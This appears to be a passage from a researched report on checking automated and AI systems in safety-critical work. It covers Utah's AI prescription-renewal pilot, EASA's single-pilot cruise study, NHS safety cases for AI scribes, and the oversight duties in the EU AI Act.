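Suppose that phase one ends without a single harmful error. If the true rate of such errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 250 cases it gives an upper limit of 3/250, or 1.2 percent. The true rate might be much lower, but the review could not rule out a rate as high as 1,200 harmful errors per 100,000 renewals.

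| Cases reviewed with no harmful error | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is more relevant to automation. If the AI hands over 28 percent of 250 requests, doctors see only 180 of the renewals that it would later issue by itself. The third row combines phases one and two as the contract describes them. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases in phase two. Doctors would then have reviewed about 350 cases by the end of that phase, and the limit would be 0.86 percent.

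Counting patients rather than renewals is sound in one respect, because the cases have to be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a patient renewing three drugs has forgotten to mention a kidney problem, the omission affects all three renewals, so they provide less evidence than renewals for three different patients would.

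However, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs are too few to show much about any one drug. If ten of the patients took blood thinners and none came to harm, the exact formula shows that the true rate of harmful errors for those drugs could still be as high as 26 percent. The rule Medical Economics describes would be much more informative because it would establish the 1.2 percent limit separately for each drug class.

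The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognise half, the limit for 250 cases doubles to 2.4 percent. If they cannot recognise errors caused by information the patient left out, the review sets no limit on those errors. The state could test for these errors by having doctors interview a random sample of patients and read their full records before seeing the AI's decision.

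The results also apply only to the system the doctors reviewed. Pavelle's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors found many of its handovers too cautious. A less cautious version would approve cases that the earlier one handed over, and the first 250 patients would provide no direct evidence about those approvals. The state's AI office has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

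Sampling in phase three is better at finding repeated errors than at protecting the patient affected by any one of them. A flaw would have to affect 59 renewals to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a 5 percent sample, or 29 renewals for the same chance in a 10 percent sample, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

### The case on access and missed medication

The state and the company argue that patients are already harmed because renewals are hard to get. The office's memo cites estimates that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can renew an eligible prescription in minutes.

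The national figure does not show how many deaths the pilot could prevent. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty obtaining medicine, including being unable to afford it. Utah has about 1 percent of the US population, so even on his estimate, its share of the deaths from this cause would be roughly 375 a year, and faster renewals could prevent only some of them. Three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

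The memo's stronger argument is that existing renewals are not very thorough either. Clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little review of each patient, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. By the break-even rule, the AI only has to let through fewer harmful errors than these services do after their own checks. The office concedes that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, so nobody can yet make that comparison with confidence. It also acknowledges that a full record matters most for long-term illness.

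What the AI should be compared with depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. Someone who would have run out of blood pressure tablets may be safer with an imperfect check than with no medicine, but someone who would have seen their own doctor could lose a better check. The pilot could separate these groups by asking patients how they would have got the drug without it.

### The doctors' objections

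In April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They warned that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after its launch. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but not of the phases in which doctors review renewals later or review only a sample.

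The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that agreement between doctors and the AI does not by itself establish safety. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or works less well for some groups of patients, and it opposes autonomous renewals until that evidence exists. The five-month results support this objection, since the reviewers depended on the AI's questions. But neither the college nor the board estimates how many patients miss doses while waiting for a renewal, a harm that would continue if the state stopped the pilot.

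The state has changed the pilot in response to criticism. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. In its May memo, the AI office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment, though patients could decline both. For blood thinners, the office proposed asking about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines before each renewal. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a doctor. The office also proposed that patients see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file before receiving any further supply.

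The visits and laboratory results would supply information from outside the chatbot's conversation, and would continue to do so after doctors stopped reviewing each renewal. But requiring them would also bring back some of the obstacles the pilot is supposed to remove. A patient who cannot get an appointment or a blood test would have to wait for a drug that is dangerous to interrupt.

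## Airliners with one pilot at the controls in cruise

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. When aircraft manufacturers proposed leaving one pilot alone at an airliner's controls in cruise, European regulators wanted proof of safety before they changed these rules. Utah, by contrast, let software renew prescriptions and planned to reduce the doctors' review as results came in.

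### How two pilots divide the work

The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft's path, mostly through the autopilot in cruise. The "pilot monitoring" talks to air traffic control, deals with faulty systems and watches what the other pilot does. The checking goes both ways. Roelen (2023), in *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, lists who would do what in an emergency or a routine change, with two pilots at the controls and with one:

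| Event | Two pilots | One pilot, the other resting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed drifts from its target | One corrects it, the other checks the correction | The lone pilot corrects it |
| Air traffic control gives an instruction | One notes it, the other checks the note | The lone pilot notes it |
| A system fails | One reconfigures it, the other flies and checks | The lone pilot does both |
| The pilot flying falls ill | The other notices and takes over | The aircraft detects it, keeps flying and wakes the other pilot |

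### What manufacturers proposed

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", according to Travel Tomorrow. One pilot would fly the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. AviTrader (2023) reported that EASA thought at the time that the Airbus A350, and possibly Boeing's 787 and 777X, would be suitable because their equipment exceeds the minimum safety standards.

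Pilots already fly alone for short periods when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a nap of up to 45 minutes. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots who take turns to rest. The proposed solo segments would last up to two and a half hours and could let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. EASA also considered a possible later stage with only one pilot for the whole flight.

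### The test of equivalent safety

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether cruising with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as cruising with two. Roelen's framework lists 26 scenarios, including a planned handover, a fire, a fuel leak, an engine failure and a hijacking. Each scenario starts with an event and branches forward wherever a person or system succeeds or fails, unlike a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its causes. If the lone pilot falls ill, for example, the first branch depends on whether the aircraft detects it.

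The plan was to give each branch a probability and each outcome a severity, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". In an invented example, if a pilot collapsed in one solo segment in 200,000 and the detector missed 10 percent of collapses, nobody would be in control in one segment in 2 million. Analysts could then compare that rate with the rate for two pilots.

The final assessment contains no such figures. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compare the two ways of flying qualitatively, asking what would replace the missing pilot's contribution in each scenario. They often could not judge the replacement because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems under development. They also leave out two of the framework's cases: unreliable speed and altitude data, and a resting pilot who falls ill.

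The evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger test of emergencies, in which nine crews flew an A350 simulator. In each flight the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario a passenger's illness got worse while bad weather closed Lisbon airport, the most likely place to land. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other.

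All nine lone pilots switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, but three rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One of the nine accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. The A350's automation helped a lot, and several pilots said an older aircraft would have been much harder to manage. No crew flew either scenario with both pilots present from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the second pilot would have made.

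In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This was not a finding that solo cruise flying is more dangerous. Rutten and colleagues looked for equivalence in each situation, a stricter test than the proposal's definition, which requires only an equivalent *overall* level of safety. A pilot who had slept in cruise might land the aircraft better, which could offset some weaker checking earlier in the flight, but the research could not establish whether solo segments would leave pilots better rested.

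### Incapacitation

A pilot can collapse, or can become confused or slow, which is harder to notice. In a 1971 simulator study that Rutten et al. cite, other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect this subtler incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten et al. therefore propose similar performance as the standard for an automatic detector.

Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that detects incapacitation as reliably as a second pilot. Cameras can track a pilot's eyes and posture, and software can look for illogical commands. But a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time, so a lack of commands is weak evidence of incapacitation. A second pilot can also notice sweating or a change in skin colour, and ask what is wrong. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes instead, a sudden collapse would go unnoticed for seven and a half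 minutes on average, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Automation could plausibly provide this safeguard in cruise, since the autopilot can keep the aircraft stable while the resting pilot wakes. The manufacturer would have to show that the detector catches partial as well as complete incapacitation, works when the pilot wears sunglasses, and rarely gives false alarms. Flights with two pilots could provide much of the evidence. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, though they decided for themselves what counted and seem to have included severe tiredness. At that rate, 59 cases would occur in about 30,000 flight hours. If the detector caught all 59, the manufacturer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 5 percent of the cases colleagues notice.

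Flying the whole trip with one pilot is much harder to justify than solo cruise. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. Thirty-two incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51 cases. Accident records probably miss single-pilot cases that ended well, but the difference is still large. It matters less for solo cruise because a second pilot is asleep nearby.

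Near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect almost instantly that the pilot was incapacitated, then choose an airport and land by itself. In effect, it would need to fly without a pilot. A pilot on the ground could help, but only if the radio link were secure and reliable. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would also remove the saving from using fewer pilots.

### Fatigue and drowsiness

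In the other simulator experiment, on an Airbus A320, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and they reported boredom throughout. These results are consistent with Bainbridge's warning about long periods of watching a screen where little happens. But the experiment had few participants, and pilots can also get tired when two are at the controls. Many respondents to the survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so.

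A camera can estimate drowsiness from how long the pilot's eyes stay closed, but a second pilot also helps to prevent drowsiness by talking. An alarm may rouse the lone pilot for a few minutes, but if the drowsiness returns, the aircraft has to wake the other pilot and cut short the rest that the solo segment was meant to provide.

Manufacturers would have to show that pilots stay alert through realistic solo segments, including at night and after several working days, and measure how often drowsiness ends a segment early. Regular visits from cabin crew might reduce boredom, but Rutten and colleagues consider them a supplement to continuous monitoring, since a pilot can fall asleep just after a visit.

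### Sleep inertia

People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten and colleagues report that it can last up to 35 minutes. In the A350 experiment, the returning captain had to wait 15 minutes after the call before acting or joining in decisions. The captain did not fully comply in 11 of the 18 flights. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and some thought adrenaline would wake them sooner in an emergency. However, research suggests that people judge their own recovery poorly.

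A sleeping pilot is a weaker safeguard than a pilot awake in the next seat. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Automation can give a resting pilot more time to wake up, for example by starting a descent when the cabin loses pressure, as some aircraft already do. Status displays can also help a returning pilot catch up. The captains in the A350 experiment rated their understanding of the situation at least as highly as the lone pilots rated theirs, but the captains had spent the solo segment in a briefing room or coffee bar and had not slept. In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted solo segment, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit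 when the fire began.

A more convincing test would wake pilots from real sleep for emergencies they do not expect, and compare them with crews who had stayed awake. It would also show which decisions a newly woken pilot can safely make. If some decisions have to wait until that pilot is more alert, the pilot at the controls and the automation must be able to handle every plausible emergency until then.

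### Cross-checks

A pilot may repeat an instruction from air traffic control correctly and then enter the wrong heading. A second pilot who heard the instruction can catch the error by checking the display. If the instruction arrives as a digital message, software can make the same check, though some regions lack coverage for these messages. Software could also ask for confirmation before a pilot shuts down an engine, or copy details of a failure into the landing calculation.

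Choosing where to land is harder to check automatically. In the A350 experiment, one lone pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and recognised the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. In another crew, the captain at first chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. Rutten and colleagues count eight flights in which the lone pilot diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and say that four crews later corrected the first choice. However, their table for the medical scenario and their account of the hydraulic one together show only two such corrections.

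A second pilot does not catch everything. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing distance calculations, so London became the nearest airport with a long enough runway. They accepted about an extra hour in the air with two hydraulic systems out of action. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether the crews had left out reverse thrust as a precaution or by mistake.

A pilot who checks their own work can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so the error and the failed check have a common cause. Software may have the same weakness. If someone transmits false satellite signals, an automatic check that uses those signals will accept the navigation computer's wrong position. Manufacturers could test their replacement for the second pilot's checks by planting errors, as the radiotherapy researchers did, and comparing how many are caught by a lone pilot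 with automation and by two pilots. The test should also count false alarms and include misleading failures that trigger no warning.

### Physiological needs

The lone pilot must stay strapped in for the whole segment because turbulence can come without warning. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, so many would need to go before a two-and-a-half-hour segment ended. Illness or menstruation can make the need more urgent and less predictable. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand the controls to the resting pilot, who may have woken only a minute earlier.

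Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in an aerospace medicine journal. Simons also worked on EASA's study, so their paper is not independent confirmation. Airbus includes a safe toilet break among its design aims, but had not explained how it would work. Shorter segments would help with planned breaks. For unplanned breaks, manufacturers would have to show that the aircraft can fly safely for several minutes with no pilot at the controls, even during a sudden failure, or that a newly woken pilot can take over immediately.

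### Replacing a person with a list of functions

One person does all of the second pilot's tasks, and the tasks support each other. Talking keeps both pilots awake, gives each a chance to notice confusion in the other, and makes them explain their decisions. Roelen's tables make the tasks look as if engineers could automate them one by one, but separate systems that monitor eyelids, check headings and suggest airports would not necessarily have caught the Lisbon mistake.

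The second pilot can also respond to problems that nobody listed. Separate systems may share a power supply or a sensor, and each can produce alarms that add to the lone pilot's work. Uber had likewise reassigned the recording job of the second operator it removed from its test cars, but after the crash in Tempe, that operator's role turned out to have been wider than recording.

If defenders of the second pilot rely on benefits that nobody can specify, no evidence could justify having only one pilot at the controls in cruise. Experiments on whole crews avoid this problem because they measure results without needing a complete list of what the second pilot does. Researchers would give the same unexpected emergencies to pairs of pilots and to lone pilots with the new automation, then compare how the flights end.

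### What each side has at stake

Airbus argues that its technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during cruise. It also has a commercial interest, since airlines would probably pay more for aircraft that needed fewer pilots. Rutten and colleagues doubt that solo segments would save much under current limits on working hours. Extending those limits could bring savings, but pilots in the A350 experiment worried that if a flight could reach its destination only by using the rest periods, waking a colleague might mean abandoning the trip. Several also said that junior pilots would hesitate to wake a captain without a very good reason.

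The pilots' unions oppose the plan. Tim Perry, Canada president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told AviTrader that having two pilots on the flight deck was safest. The European Cockpit Association argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. The unions have jobs to protect, but their members also know the work and would be on board if something went wrong. Pilots' representatives called EASA's result "a clear validation" in a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, but accepted that it was not final.

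### The agency's plans

In January 2025, before the study ended, EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It then made any new rules part of its work on a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Such a cockpit would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and health, and protect against security threats. EASA wants manufacturers to prove these systems on normal two-pilot flights before it considers removing a pilot.

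EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) extends the agency's existing priorities to the end of 2026, and a fully revised plan is due to apply from 2027. EASA is also drafting requirements for AI across aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes an agency event in Cologne where developers demonstrated systems that support pilots' decisions. Such systems might eventually help lone pilots choose an airport, the task on which those in the simulator most needed a second opinion.

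### Who should have to prove what

EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. This seems right, because manufacturers have the design details and stand to gain from the change, while passengers would bear much of the risk and cannot inspect the evidence. Flying with two pilots also has a long safety record. If regulators had to prove that solo flying was dangerous, manufacturers could benefit from withholding the information needed to judge it.

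But manufacturers must be able to meet the burden of proof. Suppose a fatal accident begins in cruise once in 10 million flights. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million solo flights without such an accident to show directly that solo flying is no worse. Nobody can gather that evidence before approval, so regulators have to rely on simulators, tests of individual systems and experience from two-pilot flights.

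They should therefore decide in advance what results would be good enough, as the researchers in the MASAI breast screening trial did by setting a limit on extra interval cancers. The 2025 assessment sets no such limit. The closest it comes is its standard for detecting incapacitation, and it has no similar standard for cross-checks or recovery from sleep.

Flights with two pilots can provide only part of the evidence needed. A system may help two pilots without being able to replace either of them, and its alarms may look effective because one of the pilots has already noticed the problem. Manufacturers could record some alarms without showing them to the crew, much as the Copenhagen researchers hid half their alerts, and compare when the system and the pilots detected each problem. They would still need simulator trials to find out how pilots behave when alone for two hours at night.

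If a manufacturer passed tests that the regulator had set beforehand, part of the burden of proof would shift to opponents, who would need to identify a danger the tests had missed or explain why the results would not hold on real flights.

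## Safety cases and oversight duties for AI in health services

In England's National Health Service (NHS), as in European aviation, the people introducing a new system are supposed to make the case that it is safe. Two standards published by the Data Coordination Board require them to analyse its hazards. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use it.

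### What the standards require

Under both standards, a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the risk assessment. The maker and the hospital each keep a hazard log, a running record of every hazard they have identified, with its causes, safeguards and remaining risk. Each also produces a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the software is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clinical Safety*, a list of requirements for suppliers, NHS England asks for dates or version numbers in the hazard log so that reviewers can follow its changes.

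According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, and British railways, petrochemical plants and the military adopted them later. The writer of a safety case usually has to show that they have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough, not just that a product meets a list of technical specifications.

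Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a company can give every customer the same DCB0129 safety case, but each hospital has to do its own DCB0160 assessment. Software that works well in a quiet consulting room may do worse in a crowded emergency department, and hospitals differ in their other safeguards. The hospital also has to consider what could go wrong when the software is updated or withdrawn. Errors can go unnoticed for a long time. After a coding fault in QRISK2, a widely used risk calculator, clinicians had to reassess seven years' worth of patients.

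NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the two standards, which means taking them into account but leaves some room to depart from them for a good reason. This duty is weaker than the word "mandatory", which Oskrochi and colleagues use, suggests. Parliament has since created powers to set information standards that health bodies must comply with, in force since July 2025, and since February 2026 the duty can extend to IT suppliers. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018 and do not use these powers, but a revision probably will.

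NHS England held a public consultation on revising both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, every group wanted clinical risk management to stay compulsory and found important gaps, including the governance of AI. Participants also thought enforcement was too weak. The 2018 versions apply until NHS England replaces them.

### An omitted allergy in the hazard log

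Many clinicians now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The NHS calls them ambient voice technology, and they are also known as AI scribes. Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell, the draft leaves this out, and the doctor approves it. Months later, another doctor reads the record and prescribes a type of penicillin. A hazard log might describe the problem like this:

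| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The record does not show a serious allergy that the patient reported |
| Possible loss | A severe allergic reaction, which can be fatal |
| Causes | The microphone misses the remark; the software mishears the drug's name; the summary leaves the remark out as unimportant |
| Safeguards | The clinician reviews the note; a pharmacist asks about allergies before supplying the drug |
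| Remaining risk | Low |

BMJ's *AI scribes* describes another possible cause. Some tools compress the recording before transcribing it, and discard sounds that the software treats as inessential.

Prescribing software can warn a doctor about an allergy only if the allergy is on the patient's list. If the hospital fills in that list from the approved note, an allergy left out of the note will be missing from the list too. The omission is then a common cause of failure, and the software does not provide a further safeguard against it.

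### "The clinician will review the note"

The "low" rating in the last row depends on how many omissions clinicians notice. In an invented example, a hospital uses the tool for 100,000 consultations a year. In 2,000 of them, the patient mentions a drug allergy that is not yet in the record, and the tool omits 100 (5 percent) of these allergies. One in ten patients with an incomplete record is later prescribed the drug, and pharmacists stop half of those prescriptions.

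| Per year | Clinicians catch 90% of omissions | Clinicians catch 40% of omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies missing from the draft | 100 | 100 |
| Allergies missing from the approved note | 10 | 60 |
| Patients prescribed the drug | 1 | 6 |
| Patients who take it | 0.5 | 3 |

One patient every two years takes the drug in the first hospital, compared with three patients a year in the second. The entry "the clinician will review the note" would be true in both.

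Clinicians are likely to miss omissions. A wrong dose is visible on the screen, but a note with a missing allergy still reads well, and the clinician can notice the gap only by remembering the conversation, which is harder when reviewing a whole morning's notes at lunchtime. Writing the note by hand also made the clinician go back over what the patient had said, and the tool removes that step. Physicists missed 40 percent of the wrong margins in automated radiotherapy plans, even with the plans in front of them.

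A hospital could measure how often clinicians catch errors by planting some in the drafts they review. Actors would play patients in recorded consultations, and researchers would delete an allergy from some of the resulting drafts. Clinicians would then review these at their normal pace, mixed in with many correct drafts. If they caught all 29 planted omissions, the hospital could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent under those conditions. With one miss, it would need 46 planted omissions for the same confidence, and with two misses, 61. The hospital should spread the omissions over many clinicians, because one careless reviewer could account for most of the misses.

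The hospital also needs to know how complete its notes were before it bought the tool, because doctors who write their own notes forget things too. If they left out 3 percent of newly reported allergies, 60 a year would be missing from the record without any AI. By the break-even rule, the tool would be no worse than the old practice if clinicians caught at least 40 percent of its omissions.

Some safeguards depend less on the clinician's memory. The tool could show a separate allergy box that the clinician must complete before saving the note, or the patient could receive a copy of the note and correct it. These changes also need analysis. For example, if the software fills the box with "none mentioned", a later reader may think the patient has no allergies.

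### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case brings such findings together. It begins with a claim precise enough to be false, such as: "In this hospital's outpatient clinics, version 3 of the tool leaves no more reported allergies out of approved notes than clinicians did when they wrote the notes themselves." The argument divides this into smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Smaller claim | Part in the argument | Evidence |
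|---|---|---|
| Drafts seldom omit an allergy | Clinicians have few omissions to find | Drafts compared with recordings, including noisy rooms and a range of accents |
| Clinicians notice most omissions | Few omissions reach the record | The test with planted omissions |
| The combined result is no worse than before | The tool does not add to the risk | An audit of notes that clinicians wrote without the tool |
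| The result lasts | An update or growing trust could undo it | The same tests after each major update and every six months |

A safety case must also address the strongest objections to it. One objection here is that clinicians in a test know they are being watched and read more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic. The test with planted omissions would then overestimate how often clinicians notice omissions in routine work.

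To answer this, the hospital would need evidence from ordinary work. Auditing random consultations would be slow, because in the invented example only one draft in 1,000 omits a newly reported allergy. Searching the transcripts for words such as "allergic" would be quicker, but it would miss every case where the software transcribed the word wrongly. The hospital could instead ask patients about allergies as they leave and compare their answers with the approved notes. This check does not depend on the recording and would protect the patients who took part. If it showed that clinicians were missing most omissions, the hospital would have to withdraw the second claim and rely on other safeguards.

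The people who write a safety case usually want the software to pass, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for objections. Having someone outside the project write the objections would help, though a small organisation may have nobody with the time.

### How well organisations follow the standards

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital technologies they used and how many had safety case reports. The 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 deployments, which counts a product once for each organisation using it. Among technologies with assurance information, 17.3 percent had reports under both standards and 70.1 percent had reports under neither. The median organisation had about a quarter of its technologies fully assured. Thirteen organisations said all their technologies were fully assured, and 16 said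 none were.

Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 technologies lack documented assurance. They seem to have taken 70 percent of all 14,747 deployments, although the organisations that gave enough data to calculate full compliance had only 9,292 deployments between them. The true total could also be larger, since three hospital trusts implausibly claimed to use just three digital technologies each.

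The survey covered all kinds of digital technology, so it does not give a rate for AI. It also counted documents without assessing their quality. Some unassessed software is probably harmless, and a hospital with a complete set of safety cases may have written "the clinician will review" in all of them without testing that claim.

Lack of staff explains part of the problem. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release from August 2026, describes a follow-up by the same researchers. NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers, and the regional bodies that plan services had 0.4. Even these figures may be too high, because most officers did the work alongside another job. The average trust in the survey had 107 technologies. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, the trust has less than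 three days of officer time a year for each technology, which would hardly cover a single test with planted errors.

The researchers also blame poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective assurance processes. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to enforce the standards. They also suggest combining central assessment of products with local risk management. That would save hospitals from duplicating each other's work on the same software, but each would still have to find out how its own clinicians use it.

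### Note-taking tools and medical device law

The standards have mattered more for AI scribes since July 2026, when the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decided which of these tools count as medical devices. According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter or suggest codes for conditions that the speakers named. A tool is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review.

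Whether the tool counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, which the MHRA regards as administrative. But in all five examples the MHRA gives of tools that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output. Its guidance includes no evidence on how well clinicians do this. The MHRA does name invented content as a known hazard of such software, and it tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings.

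On the same day, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to hospital leaders. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. Boards should make sure staff have training, the organisation has considered automation bias, and someone monitors risks and outcomes. NHS England and the MHRA do not ask boards to measure how many errors the users' review catches.

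The BMJ reported that doctors and patient advocates objected that the MHRA's decision relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians points out in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that suppliers previously had to register their tools as Class I medical devices to join an NHS list of suppliers. Losing that requirement may matter less than it sounds, because manufacturers of Class I devices classify their own products, and only higher classes need certification by an outside body. The objection about clinicians is harder to answer, because patients depend on clinicians' judgement whether or not the tool counts as a device, and nobody has to test how reliable that judgement is.

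### The National Commission's recommendations

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- The MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages, like learner drivers with L-plates, starting under close supervision.
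- Monitoring of AI medical devices should continue throughout their working life.
- The public should be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger powers of enforcement.

Like Utah's plan for prescription renewals, staged authorisation would need a pass mark that the regulator sets in advance.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's recommendation that contracts between manufacturers and health providers state which risk controls each will supply, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This addresses the danger Kroll and colleagues described, of a nurse taking the blame for a chatbot's error. For an AI scribe, the contract could require the supplier to report how often its drafts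 omit allergies, and the hospital to give clinicians enough time to review the drafts. The Commission also wants a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a product.

The proposals for staged authorisation and continuous monitoring cover medical devices, so they would not apply to a tool that only drafts notes unless the definition of a device changed. The Commission recommended updating the definition and found that self-declared Class I registration leaves the risks of many products poorly understood. According to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out first steps for each. Acceptance does not yet change what suppliers or hospitals have to do.

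The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomed the report. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, Taylor (2026) quotes HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, who supported shared responsibility and easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns. She particularly welcomed the recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers during design and testing on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. That guidance would be a good place for the MHRA to ask manufacturers to test whether users notice a product's errors.

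HSSIB has also begun investigating the use of ambient voice technology in hospitals. Benneyworth says the technology's safety implications are not fully understood. Investigators could find out how long clinicians spend reviewing each draft and what they miss. Those findings would give hospitals a better basis for a hazard log entry than a statement that clinicians review the drafts.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

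The European Union has written human oversight into law more explicitly. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
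- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties have not started yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include software that prioritizes emergency calls or triages emergency patients, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the date as August 2028. A tool that only drafts consultation notes would probably fall into neither group, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

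Article 14 would probably require the provider of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software to let dispatchers see during a call whether the software is working. It would do less about the alerts' lack of effect, because it specifically covers relying on a system too much but not too little.

The Act is weakest on overseers. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 states how an organisation should test that competence, how many errors an overseer may miss, or how to maintain the overseer's skill once the software does most of the work. A hospital could therefore give its doctors an hour's course on automation bias and record that they are aware of it, although knowing about a bias does not stop people from having it. American rules for reactor operators, by contrast,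 specify hours of practice and a yearly test.

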